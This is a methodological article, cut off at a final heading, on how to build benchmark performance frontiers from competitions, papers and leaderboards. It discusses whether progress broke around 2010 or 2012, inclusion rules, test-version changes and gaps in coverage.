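# Constructing a performance frontier from published AI results

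## What a performance frontier is and what a break around 2012 would look like

A performance frontier is the best result known on a benchmark at each date. A benchmark is a shared test on which artificial intelligence (AI) researchers compare their systems, such as a fixed set of photographs that a program has to label. A plot of the best published score over time is a flat line that steps up or down each time somebody publishes a better one. People use these plots to judge how fast AI has improved and whether the pace ever changed.

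Researchers most often look for the change credited to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which took over image and speech recognition in the early 2010s. This change is usually dated to 2012. Whether a frontier shows a break in that year, and how large the break is, depends partly on actual research progress and partly on which results the frontier's builder included and how they dated each one.

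### Benchmarks, results and records

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The metric summarizes a system's performance as a single number. The data include at least a test set, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines as a dataset separate from the training data and reserved for evaluation. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Its usual metric is the error rate, the share of test images that a system labels incorrectly, so each mislabeled image adds 0.01 percentage points.

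A result is one system's score on the test set, with a date attached, but a system can have more than one such score. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained five networks on MNIST and picked the one that did best on undistorted training images. It then got 0.35 percent of the test set wrong, though its lowest test error was 0.32 percent. They were right to present 0.35 percent as their result, because nobody can select the 0.32 version without first looking at the test answers.

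Not every result belongs on a frontier. An inclusion rule is a written rule that fixes which results are eligible, and a record is a result better than every eligible result dated before it. For a measure such as error, where lower is better, the frontier at date t is

F(t) = the lowest error among all eligible results dated t or earlier.

For accuracy, "lowest" becomes "highest". The function can only stay the same or improve. It tracks the best result known at each date rather than the best possible one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a project on sudden jumps in technology, uses the same rule.

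Six invented results show the definition at work. The inclusion rule here bars extra training data, meaning training data beyond what the benchmark supplies.

| Result | Date | Error | Eligible? | Record? | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2008 | 30.0% | yes | yes (first result) | 30.0% |
| B | June 2009 | 27.0% | yes | yes | 27.0% |
| C | February 2010 | 28.5% | yes | no | 27.0% |
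| D | May 2011 | 24.0% | no, extra training data | no | 27.0% |
| E | September 2011 | 25.5% | yes | yes | 25.5% |
| F | October 2012 | 17.0% | yes | yes | 17.0% |

Result C is eligible but worse than B, so it doesn't move the frontier. Result D is the best system of its day, but the rule against extra training data excludes it. Without that rule, D would be a record, E would no longer be one, and the fall in October 2012 would shrink from 8.5 points to 7, even though the systems are the same.

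### Level shift and slope change

A break in a frontier can take two forms. A level shift is a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the yearly rate. In both columns below, error falls by one point a year through 2011.

| Year | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 30 | 30 |
| 2009 | 29 | 29 |
| 2010 | 28 | 28 |
| 2011 | 27 | 27 |
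| 2012 | 20 | 24 |
| 2013 | 19 | 21 |
| 2014 | 18 | 18 |
| 2015 | 17 | 15 |
| 2016 | 16 | 12 |

The first column shows a level shift. An improvement in 2012 adds six points to the usual one-point gain, and the field then goes back to gaining a point a year, so its lead over the old trend stays at six points through 2016. The second column shows a slope change. The field gains three points every year from 2012 on, so its lead grows from two points in 2012 to ten in 2016. A slope change is a much bigger claim because it means that the field got better at making progress, rather than, roughly speaking, benefiting from a single improvement.

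Statisticians put both into one equation, which they use to study trends that some event interrupts. In the notation of *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, and leaving out the term for noise, it reads

Y = β0 + β1·t + β2·D + β3·(t − T)·D,

where t is time, T is the moment of the break, and D is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The coefficient β2 is the level shift and β3 the slope change. With the break at 2011, the last year of the old trend, the first column gives β2 = −6 and β3 = 0, and the second gives β2 = 0 and β3 = −2. But measure the new slope from 2012 instead, and the second column gives β2 = −2. A shift of one year in the assumed break has produced a small level shift in a series that has none.

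Real frontiers are also harder to read than these columns, which have a new result every year. If researchers had published only in 2008, 2011 and 2014, both columns would contain the same three numbers: 30, 27 and 18. A reader would see three points of progress followed by nine, and could not tell whether six of the nine came from a single jump. Drawing the frontier would add to the confusion, because the line would stay flat from 2011 to 2014 and then drop sharply, which looks like a level shift in both cases. A result from 2013 would help, since the columns are two points apart that year (19 and 21), and one from 2016 would help more, since they are then four points apart (16 and 12).

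In *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024) note that the equation needs at least two dates on each side of the break, and that published rules of thumb recommend six, eight or twelve. They had more than 320,000 mathematics scores from Dutch pupils, but only three test dates after the first COVID school closure. Their basic model put the slope change at −7.34. Adding a term for the second closure moved it to −1.54, and allowing the underlying trend to curve moved it to +24.78. The large number of scores did not make up for the shortage of dates. Pupils' average scores differ from a frontier, which follows only the best result, but an estimate of a frontier's slope change would be no more reliable with only two records after the supposed break.

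In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in image and language tasks, of which only 1,935 (51 percent) had results from three or more dates. Among the better-documented benchmarks, they sorted 1,079 curves of best results by shape. Of these, 460 grew steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stagnated and then burst upwards. The last shape is what people mean by a break, but it fits a level shift and the start of a steeper slope equally well. Because of this ambiguity, researchers at AI Impacts generally kept the old rate as their forecast after one jump and started a new, faster trend only after two in a row.

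### Why 2012, and the case for 2010

Before deep learning, neural networks were out of fashion. By 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, which separate categories by drawing the widest possible margin between them. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, support vector machines won the first two editions of ILSVRC, the yearly ImageNet image-recognition competition, in 2010 and 2011. In speech recognition the leading method was the Gaussian mixture model, which represents each fragment of sound as a blend of bell curves. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto, won ILSVRC, beating the previous year's winner by about ten percentage points. When its designers presented it to computer vision researchers that October, Yann LeCun, who had built similar networks in the 1990s, called it a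 turning point, and 2012 has been the customary date for that turning point ever since.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, argue in Appendix D of their paper for 2010. They were studying compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a system, across 123 milestone systems, and they needed a year in which to start the deep learning era. AlexNet was large, ran on graphics cards (chips built for video games that happen to suit neural networks) and beat the traditional methods. Earlier systems had some or all of these features. Researchers had spelled out the use of graphics cards for machine learning by 2005, and models at least as large as AlexNet existed in the 2000s. As for depth, Cireşan's group had trained a network with nine hidden layers in 2010, against AlexNet's eight layers. (It was not their best one, though.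 The nine-layer network got 0.44 percent of MNIST wrong, and the record went to a shallower one.)

Performance results are the most important evidence for a frontier, and the cleanest series is from MNIST. The best error rate was 0.40 percent in 2003 and 0.39 percent in 2006. Cireşan's group reached 0.35 percent in March 2010. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported 0.31 percent. In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) listed a further result of 0.27 percent and a new one of 0.23 percent, close to the human error rate of about 0.2 percent. On the test set of 10,000 images, the best result therefore improved by one image between 2003 and 2006, did not change until 2010, and then improved by sixteen images in two years,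 all before AlexNet.

That does look like a break at 2010, but a peculiar one. The first improvement, from 39 errors to 35, is so small that it could easily have disappeared on a fresh sample of 10,000 digits, so the evidence for a break is the whole run of results. The last three results come from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained models, and a rule excluding ensembles would remove all three. Neural networks had also set the 2003 and 2006 records, so the change on MNIST was from smaller or more elaborate networks to big ones trained on graphics cards, whereas on ImageNet neural networks displaced a rival method. MNIST is therefore little help in dating when deep learning overtook all other methods.

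For speech, Sevilla and colleagues rely less on scores than on what researchers believed. A 2009 workshop organised by Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton proposed that the field would need deep networks, and on their reading this was the dominant view by early 2012. Their main evidence is *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), in which groups from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM set out a shared position. The groups reported that deep networks had done well against highly tuned Gaussian mixture systems on five large-vocabulary tasks, in some cases beating the best known results by a wide margin. The article is dated November 2012, two months after the competition that AlexNet won, but it reviews work from the preceding years. A frontier that dated those results by the review would wrongly place the change in speech after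 the change in images.

The third case is traffic signs. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* reports that more than 20 teams entered the online stage of a German competition in January 2011, with methods that included support vector machines and random forests, and that the best entry, from Cireşan's institute in Switzerland, classified 98.98 percent of the images correctly. *Man vs. Computer*, by the organisers Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), reports that convolutional networks, AlexNet's family, outperformed the human test persons at the final later that year. These results are good evidence that deep networks were winning image competitions before AlexNet, but they cannot show a break in a frontier because there is no older trend to compare them with. The benchmark was new, and earlier work on traffic signs used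 private collections of images that nobody could compare.

The same February 2012 paper by Cireşan and colleagues contains a stronger example. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten categories, they again used an ensemble and cut the error from a previous best of 18.50 percent to 11.21 percent. This drop of more than seven points on natural images came about seven months before AlexNet's win.

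Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the starting date is open to reasonable debate. They use 2010 by default, but starting in 2012 barely changes the result. Training compute doubled every 5.6 months if the era starts in 2010 and every 5.7 months if it starts in 2012, compared with roughly every 20 months before. Their data also show both kinds of break. Around 2010 the growth rate changed with no visible jump. In late 2015 there was a level shift, when a group of very large models appeared with training compute a hundred to a thousand times above the existing trend, which then grew no faster than that trend.

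The reassurance about dates does not extend to performance. Their compute trend lines run for a decade or more through some 90 systems, so moving one end by two years barely changes the slope. The nearest thing in their data to a frontier is the series of models that set a new record for compute. It has only seven models from 2009 to 2016, and the doubling time could lie anywhere from 3.1 to 11.9 months. They warn that outliers tend to dominate fits of this sort. Performance frontiers usually have about as few points. ILSVRC began in 2010 and has only two winning entries before AlexNet, so it can neither confirm nor refute a break at 2010. On MNIST, the run of records ends in 2012.

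A researcher building a frontier works in roughly this order. They choose a benchmark, check that the test stayed the same throughout, and decide where to search for results. They then write inclusion rules, which state whether to count ensembles, results that used extra training data, preprints (papers posted publicly before or without peer review) and later corrections. After dating every result that meets the rules, they sort the table, pick out the records and draw the line.

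## Choosing the benchmark and keeping the test the same

A researcher who claims that progress sped up in 2012 needs several records from before 2010 to show how fast it was before. ILSVRC can't provide them because its results start in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the competition, gives the winners' top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. It was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet had the lowest error among entries that used only the supplied training images, at 16.4 percent.

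A line through the first two results falls by 2.4 points a year and reaches 23.4 percent in 2012, so AlexNet came in seven points below the old trend. But a straight line fits any two points perfectly, and nothing is left over to show how much yearly progress normally varied. A field that gained 2.4 points in one year might gain five in the next, or none. The fall in 2012 was certainly large, but the trend it departed from is close to a guess. (The first year's test images have a short history of their own in later papers, which helps a little.)

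### Benchmarks with a longer past

The usual alternatives are MNIST (digits), PASCAL VOC (photographs), TIMIT and Switchboard (recorded speech), and Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text, which researchers use to test how well a system predicts the next word).

| Benchmark | Start | Results before 2012 | Room left in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1994 | six or seven records on one test | almost none |
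| PASCAL VOC | 2005 | three competition years on shared images | ample for locating objects |
| TIMIT and Switchboard | around 1990 | spread over two decades of papers | ample |
| Penn Treebank | early 1990s | spread over two decades of papers | ample, but the ceiling is uncertain |
| ILSVRC | 2010 | two winners, on different tests | ample |

MNIST has the cleanest history. The dataset was ready by the summer of 1994, according to Yadav and Bottou, in *Cold Case*, and the test images have not changed since. The results table in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, adds two earlier records to the run that began with 40 errors in 2003: 70 errors in 1998 and 56 in 2002. It also dates the result of 27 errors to 2011. That makes seven records before 2012, or six without the 31 errors that Cireşan and colleagues reported and the table omits. (Even the current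 record could be a matter of dispute. Deng (2012), in *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research*, still gave it as 27 errors that November, nine months after Cireşan and colleagues had posted 23.)

A frontier that starts in 2003 shows almost no improvement for seven years and then a burst. One that starts in 1998 also shows an earlier period of progress, in which the number of errors fell by 30 in five years, or six a year. After barely changing for seven years, it fell by another 12 between March 2010 and February 2012, again about six a year. Measured by the number of misclassified images, the burst looks like a return to the earlier pace. Measured as a percentage, it was faster, with errors falling 34 percent in two years compared with 43 percent in the first five. The early pace is less certain, because researchers were already publishing benchmarks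 on this data in 1994 and the result listed under 1998 may be older.

MNIST's weakness is that it leaves little room for improvement. People get about 20 of the test images wrong, and by 2006 the best system made only about 19 more errors than they did. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) puts current accuracy at about 99.87 percent, or 13 errors, and describes the benchmark as essentially solved. The human rate was therefore not a hard limit, but a field with 35 errors left that eliminated six a year would run out of errors within six years, too soon for a lasting change in slope to be visible.

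The steps are also too small to trust one by one. Yadav and Bottou give a rule for two systems scored on the same images. Let a be the number of images that only the old system gets wrong and b the number that only the new one gets wrong. The new system is better, with 95 percent confidence, if

a − b ≥ 1.7·√(a + b).

The 2006 record was better by one image, which fails the rule no matter which images each system got wrong. The 2010 record was better by four images. It passes if the new network made no mistake that the old one had avoided, because the threshold is then 3.4. A single such mistake raises the threshold to 4.2, and the record fails.

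PASCAL VOC has the opposite problem, with plenty of room for improvement but a test that kept changing. The organisers' slides, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describe a newly annotated dataset every year and a list of object classes that grew from four to ten to twenty. In their later retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain that from 2009 they kept the old images and added new ones. This gives a common test for 2009 to 2012, but only one of those years is before 2010. The competition also ended before deep networks were applied to it. Researchers later got large improvements on VOC from networks first trained on ImageNet, so a rule against extra training data would exclude much of that improvement from a VOC frontier.

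Speech is probably the best place to look for a trend before 2010. The records go back about twenty years, and deep networks beat older recognisers by wide margins around 2012, which shows that plenty of errors remained. But Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls from which evaluators have drawn several test sets, so two papers can both report "Switchboard" scores on different calls. Penn Treebank is as old, but nobody knows exactly what the best possible score is. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a tracker built at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that people predict English text at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Later estimates for some texts are much higher.

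No single benchmark serves every purpose, so it makes sense to use ILSVRC to measure the size of the 2012 drop in error and at least one older benchmark, preferably in speech, to measure the pace of progress before then.

### How ILSVRC changed under the same name

ILSVRC has always had 1,000 categories, but some of them changed in 2011 and 2012. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which systems also mark where an object is, and they changed 321 categories. They removed "New Zealand beach", for example, because it is hard to draw a box around a beach. In 2012 they replaced another 90 categories with breeds of dog, bringing the total to 120 breeds. Only 639 categories appear in every year from 2010 to 2014. The test set also shrank, from 150,000 images in 2010 to 100,000 in 2011. From 2012 to 2014 both the categories and the test images stayed the same.

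Russakovsky and colleagues compare all five years anyway, because every edition had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. This constant scale means that a random guess is equally unlikely to be right in any year, but it doesn't show how hard the labels are to tell apart. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) print photographs of a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog, two separate ILSVRC categories that most people would struggle to distinguish. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score at best measures performance on one dataset and one problem, and that any wider conclusion needs an additional assumption, which here is that the tests were equally hard.

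Several teams were still using the older methods in 2012, so their results help check whether that year's test was harder than the 2011 one. The best entry without deep learning had an error rate of 25.8 percent in 2011 and 26.2 percent in 2012. Either the later test was harder or progress on the older methods had stalled. The 0.4-point difference could be chance, since the organisers' 99.9 percent confidence interval for the 2012 entry runs from 25.71 to 26.65. The lack of improvement is harder to attribute to chance, because if the older methods had repeated their earlier gain of 2.4 points, they would have reached 23.4 percent, well below that interval.

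Each category has 100 test images, so the 90 new dog breeds make up 9 percent of the test. To account for the missing 2.8 points on their own, they would have to be about 31 points harder than the categories they replaced (0.09 × 31 ≈ 2.8). A difference that large seems unlikely, although the new breeds may also have made the other 30 or so breeds harder to identify.

Three teams entered in both years, with mixed results. The error rate of Xerox's research centre, which won in 2011, rose from 25.8 to 27.1 percent. The University of Amsterdam's fell from 31.0 to 29.6 percent, and a University of Tokyo team's fell from 36.0 to 26.2 percent. The Tokyo team had adopted Fisher vectors, a way of summarising an image's local details that Xerox had used successfully in the earlier competitions. So the best 2012 entry using the older methods had roughly the same technique and score as the 2011 winner,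 which is more consistent with those methods having stalled than with the test having become much harder. But none of the three teams is known to have entered the same system twice.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton came closer to a controlled comparison in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper. They trained one network on the 2010 images and another of the same design on the 2012 images. The error rate was 17.0 percent on the 2010 test images and 18.2 percent on the 2012 validation images, so the 2012 version was about 1.2 points harder, at least for this kind of network. The difference may have been larger or smaller for older methods. If it was also 1.2 points for them, and all of it arose between 2011 and 2012, they really improved by 0.8 points that year, a third of their improvement the year before. The harder test would then explain some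 of the apparent stall, but most of the stall would be real.

These 1.2 points have little effect on the break. The fall from the 2011 winner to AlexNet is 9.4 points. If the test got harder in 2012, the like-for-like fall was about 10.6 points. If it got harder in 2011 instead, the fall stays at 9.4, but progress between 2010 and 2011 rises from 2.4 points to 3.6. The jump therefore changes by an eighth at most, while the old rate, which was already uncertain, changes by half. A researcher can avoid the problem by comparing AlexNet with the 2012 runner-up, since both were tested on the same images. That gap is 9.8 points, but it measures a lead over rivals rather than progress over time.

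### Validation scores and test scores

Most benchmarks come with a second set of labelled images, the validation set, which researchers use to tune and compare their systems before the final test. ILSVRC's validation set has 50,000 images with public labels, but the organisers have kept the test labels hidden in every edition after the first. A team that tries ten variants can therefore score all ten on the validation set but may have test scores for only one or two. Papers often put both kinds of score in one table.

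For ILSVRC, validation and test error rates differ little. Krizhevsky and colleagues treat them as interchangeable because in their experience they differ by no more than 0.1 points. Their five-network entry had an error rate of 16.4 percent on both sets, and a seven-network version had 15.4 percent on validation and 15.3 percent on the test. Szegedy and colleagues report 6.67 percent on both for GoogLeNet, which won in 2014.

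Validation scores still deserve some suspicion, because researchers use them to pick their best model, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Szegedy and colleagues chose the single network for their comparisons this way. With seven candidates and 50,000 images the effect is slight, but it grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of images. A reasonable rule is to use the test score wherever one exists, to accept a validation score only if it is labeled as one, and not to count a validation score as a record if it wins by 0.1 points or less.

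### One view or many

A system can also process each test image more than once. AlexNet's input was a 224-by-224-pixel square cut from a 256-by-256 image. At test time its designers cut out five such squares, one from each corner and one from the centre, added their mirror images, and averaged the network's ten predictions. This lowered one network's error on the 2010 test from 18.3 to 17.0 percent, with no further training.

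GoogLeNet's designers went much further. They resized each image to four scales and took three large squares from each. From every square they took the four corners, the centre and the whole square shrunk to fit, and then they mirrored everything. That makes 4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 144 views. The validation errors were:

| Views per image | One network | Seven networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.07% | 8.09% |
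| 10 | 9.15% | 7.62% |
| 144 | 7.89% | 6.67% |

One network with 144 views is slightly more accurate than seven networks with one view each. A rule that excludes ensembles but ignores the number of views would therefore still allow a more effective way to raise accuracy with extra computation.

Extra views also inflate the apparent progress between years. On the 2012 validation images, a single AlexNet-style network with ten views had an error of 18.2 percent, and a single GoogLeNet with 144 views had an error of 7.89 percent, an improvement of 10.3 points. With ten views for both networks, the improvement is 9.05 points, so about an eighth of the apparent progress came from the extra views.

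These scores are still reasonable to accept, because the views need no new data or training, every competitor was free to use them, and a frontier follows the best known result, however much computation it took. Szegedy and colleagues concede that such aggressive cropping may be unnecessary in real applications. A practical approach is to accept the published score, record the number of views, and draw a second frontier from ten-view scores if enough papers report them. The effect is modest for 2012, when AlexNet's 9.4-point fall in error would have been about 1.3 points smaller without its ten views.

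### Keeping the versions apart

Every result in the dataset should carry an identifier for the exact test behind it, in the form "ILSVRC-2012, validation" and not "ImageNet". Four scores that all pass for AlexNet's show why:

| System | Test version | Views | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | ILSVRC-2010, test | 1 | 18.3% |
| One network | ILSVRC-2010, test | 10 | 17.0% |
| One network | ILSVRC-2012, validation | 10 | 18.2% |
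| Five networks | ILSVRC-2012, test | 10 | 16.4% |

Results from two versions of a benchmark should stay separate unless somebody has scored the same system on both. Even closely related versions can give different scores, as MNIST shows. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000 from the original source. A network that got 0.82 percent of the released digits wrong got 1.08 percent of the reconstructed ones wrong. Chance may explain part of this gap, because the margins of error just overlap. But the gap of 0.26 percentage points is larger than all the progress on MNIST from 2003 to 2012, which was 0.17 points. The ranking of systems changed much less than their scores did, which is the reason to compare systems on the same images.

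Linking two tests requires at least one system scored on both, and one may not be enough. Eckersley and Nasser's tracker keeps VOC 2007 and VOC 2010 separate and lists several object detectors under both, scored from 0 to 100 with higher being better. Regionlets scores 41.7 on the 2007 images and 39.7 on the 2010 ones. A method based on and-or trees drops from 34.7 to 29.4, while a hierarchical model from 2010 rises from 29.6 to 36.0. Depending on which method is used to link the tests, the later one is about two points harder, five points harder or six points easier. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers entered different configurations under one title, so a builder should check that the system is the same on both tests, and use several systems if possible.

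Rerunning old systems on a common test is better than converting scores. Eckersley and Nasser recommend this for the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest with new questions each time. They suggest that the organisers also put each year's questions to the best earlier entrants. Everingham and colleagues did something similar for VOC. Every entrant from 2009 to 2012 had submitted predictions for the 2009 test images, so the organisers could score four years of systems on one set. A frontier built from these scores still needs a note that later entrants may have had more training images.

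When a builder joins two versions of a benchmark, the dataset should name the model used to link them and state the correction. For ILSVRC the note might read: "2010 and 2012 joined through one AlexNet-style network, 17.0 percent on the 2010 test and 18.2 percent on 2012 validation; 2010 scores raised by 1.2 points." No such model links the 2011 winner to the other years, so a strict rule would exclude it and leave only one competition result before AlexNet. A builder who wants to keep it has to state the assumption that the 2011 test was as hard as those of 2010 and 2012.

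## Collecting results from competitions, papers and leaderboards

After choosing one version of a test, a builder has to find the scores researchers got on it. Competition organisers publish every entrant's score. Papers report new scores whether or not a competition is running. Leaderboards are ranked tables of results, and those that aggregators compile from papers save the builder a lot of reading. Each source misses results that another has, and on the 2010 ImageNet test the choice of source changes the size of AlexNet's jump by 2.5 percentage points.

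### What the 2010 competition recorded

According to the timetable in ImageNet (2010), teams in the first ILSVRC could download the 150,000 test images, without labels, on 16 June 2010. They had until 30 August to submit up to five guesses per image, and the organisers posted the scores on 3 September. Only the organisers had the labels, so no team could score many versions of a system on the test images and report only the best. The timetable also dates every result to within days.

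Competition organisers also publish poor results that would rarely appear in papers. The last team on ImageNet's results page got 98.8 percent of the images wrong, only slightly better than the 99.5 percent expected from five random guesses among 1,000 categories.

A competition only records results from the teams that enter. The first ImageNet competition had more than 150 registrations but only 35 submissions, from 11 teams, according to its results slides. The winners, a group from the electronics company NEC, the University of Illinois and Rutgers University, had a top-5 error of 28.2 percent. Xerox's research centre came second with 33.6 percent and the University of Tokyo third with 44.6 percent. If the winners had not entered, the first record on this test would have been more than five percentage points worse.

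Competitions also end. Once the next ILSVRC moved to a new test, there was no official way to enter a better system against the 2010 images. The 2010 test stayed in use because the organisers later released its labels, as Russakovsky and colleagues mention in a footnote. Anybody could then score a system on it, and new records appeared in papers instead of the competition.

### What papers add

Krizhevsky and colleagues compared AlexNet's 17.0 percent error on the 2010 test with two earlier results. The competition's winner had 28.2 percent, and the best result published between the competition and AlexNet was 25.7 percent. That result came from Fisher vectors, the technique Xerox had used to finish second in the competition with 33.6 percent. The runner-up's method therefore overtook the winner's after the deadline, which the competition's results page doesn't show.

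| Sources searched | Best before AlexNet | AlexNet | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition page, plus AlexNet's paper | 28.2% | 17.0% | 11.2 points |
| Competition page and all papers | 25.7% | 17.0% | 8.7 points |
| The same, with AlexNet's score taken from its abstract | 25.7% | 18.9% | 6.8 points |

Leaving out the middle record makes the fall 29 percent larger. It also removes the only evidence of how fast the field was moving before, because one earlier record isn't enough to calculate a rate of progress. Including the Fisher vector result gives one earlier step, of 2.5 points, and AlexNet's step is about three and a half times as big. But this comparison depends heavily on a single entry. If the NEC group had not entered in 2010, the two steps would have been 7.9 and 8.7 points, and AlexNet would look like the second of two similar improvements.

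The 25.7 percent also slightly supports the assumption that the 2011 test was about as hard as the 2010 one, because Xerox won in 2011 with almost the same error, 25.8 percent. But nobody has shown that both figures came from the same system.

The last row of the table comes from a discrepancy between an abstract and its paper. The abstract on the conference's website gives AlexNet's error on the 2010 test as 18.9 percent, but the paper gives 17.0, possibly because the abstract is older than the final version. Someone who collected scores from abstracts would understate the jump by almost two points, so scores should always come from the results table.

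Papers lack a competition's protection against selective reporting. Once the 2010 labels were public, a researcher could score many variants and publish the best. This matters little with 150,000 test images, since chance moves a 25 percent error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. On a test with a few thousand images, picking the best variant could easily produce a false record.

A more serious problem is that researchers choose which earlier results to compare themselves with. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) measured how often those comparisons are out of date in graph learning, which deals with data in the form of networks, such as molecules or papers that cite each other. Ritzert extracted 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers, then checked whether each method's score was as good as the best one already published for it. In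 67.1 percent of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly better score in an earlier paper. In 38.5 percent of cases, using the better score would have closed at least half of the gap between that method and the best known result.

Some of these gaps may not be real because, as Ritzert acknowledges, the collection can mix results from incompatible experiments. Image recognition around 2010 was also a smaller field, in which researchers could more easily keep track of each other. But a comparison table that includes an outdated rival makes the new system's lead look bigger than it was, and anyone who copies the table into a frontier repeats that error.

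### Papers with Code

For several years most people who wanted a ready-made frontier went to Papers with Code, a free website that linked papers to their software and ranked their results. In a presentation summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Robert Stojnic of Papers with Code said the site covered more than 120,000 papers and 2,500 leaderboards. People annotated the leaderboards by hand, with some automation.

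Part of that automation was AxCell, a program that extracts results from papers. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) reports that AxCell, like most programs of its kind, takes only the best score from each paper. That is enough for a frontier with no restrictions, but not when an inclusion rule excludes the best score. For example, the AlexNet paper reports results for both a single network and several networks combined. A builder who excludes ensembles needs the single-network result, which a table of best scores may not include.

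Ott and colleagues, who used data from Papers with Code to sort progress curves, checked by hand how complete the site was. They picked 20 datasets at random, ten for language and ten for images. They found 7,595 papers on Google Scholar that had introduced or cited these datasets, and read a random 365 of the citing papers. Of those, 14 (3.84 percent) reported a result that was a record at the time. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would contain records. Papers with Code had records from 95, so Ott and colleagues estimated its coverage at 95/291, or 32.6 percent.

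The estimate of 3.84 percent is based on only 14 papers with records in a sample of 365. They chose the sample size to get a margin of error of five percentage points, which is reasonable for a share near one half but is larger than the share they found. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 6.3 percent, which implies between 175 and 481 papers with records and coverage between 20 and 54 percent.

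Their count is also ambiguous. They describe looking for records that Papers with Code did not already have, but then treat the 14 as all the records in the sample. If the 14 were only the missing ones, the total would be 291 plus 95, and coverage would be about 25 percent. On any of these readings, the site was missing a large share of records, probably more than half.

Missing records do less harm if they are spread evenly over time. If a site loses two out of three records at random, the frontier keeps roughly the same overall slope, but its average step becomes about three times as large and its flat stretches about three times as long. Steady progress looks jumpy, although no particular year stands out.

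The gaps in Papers with Code were uneven. Ott and colleagues drew on results from 2008 onwards, but the number of benchmarks in their data begins to rise only in 2013, and language benchmarks have few results of any kind before 2015. Some of this growth was real, because deep learning brought more researchers and benchmarks, but some probably reflects who filled in the tables and which papers they knew. Ott and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found a bias towards recent work, but also that most missing papers had few citations. This is only partly reassuring, since a paper that held a record for six months in 2009 may well have few citations today.

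The entries can also be wrong. *LEGOBench* (2024), a test of automatic leaderboard construction that uses the site's data, warns that somebody could add false results to favour a particular group. It also relies on the site to credit each score to the right paper when other papers repeat that score in their comparisons. A wrong credit can give a record the wrong date. Ott and colleagues found 87 metrics for which the site treated higher scores as better on one benchmark and lower scores as better on another, and 662 that it treated consistently. If a metric's direction is labelled wrongly, a program that relies on the label will pick out the worst results as records.

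### How thin early coverage creates a break

The years with poor coverage end around when people expect to find the break. Suppose the best error in a field falls by exactly two points every year, but a leaderboard has only the benchmark's first result, one mediocre result from 2009, and everything from 2012 on. Progress will appear to speed up after 2009, even though it was steady.

| Year | True best error | Results on the leaderboard | Frontier from the leaderboard |
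|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2006 | 38 | none | 40 |
| 2007 | 36 | none | 40 |
| 2008 | 34 | none | 40 |
| 2009 | 32 | 39 | 39 |
| 2010 | 30 | none | 39 |
| 2011 | 28 | none | 39 |
| 2012 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 2013 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2014 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

The leaderboard's frontier improves by one point in seven years, then by 13 points in 2012, and then by two points a year. The level shift and slope change that make this look like a break are not real.

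Two errors make the progress in 2012 look more sudden than it was. First, the missing records leave the line flat when it should be falling, so years of progress appear all at once. Second, without the better results, the mediocre result from 2009 counts as a record, which makes the earlier rate of progress look like a quarter of a point a year. At that rate, 13 points would have taken 52 years.

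The second error is more damaging because the 2009 result makes there appear to be a trend. Without it, a careful reader would see a single early point followed by a seven-year gap and conclude that the data can't show the earlier rate. Anyone building a frontier should therefore check each early record on a leaderboard, even when there are only two or three.

Comparison tables in later papers can create the same illusion. Researchers in 2013 who wanted to show how much deep networks had improved performance needed only one respectable older result for comparison, not necessarily the best. A leaderboard that takes its early entries from such tables will contain whichever older results were convenient.

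### The closure of Papers with Code and its revival

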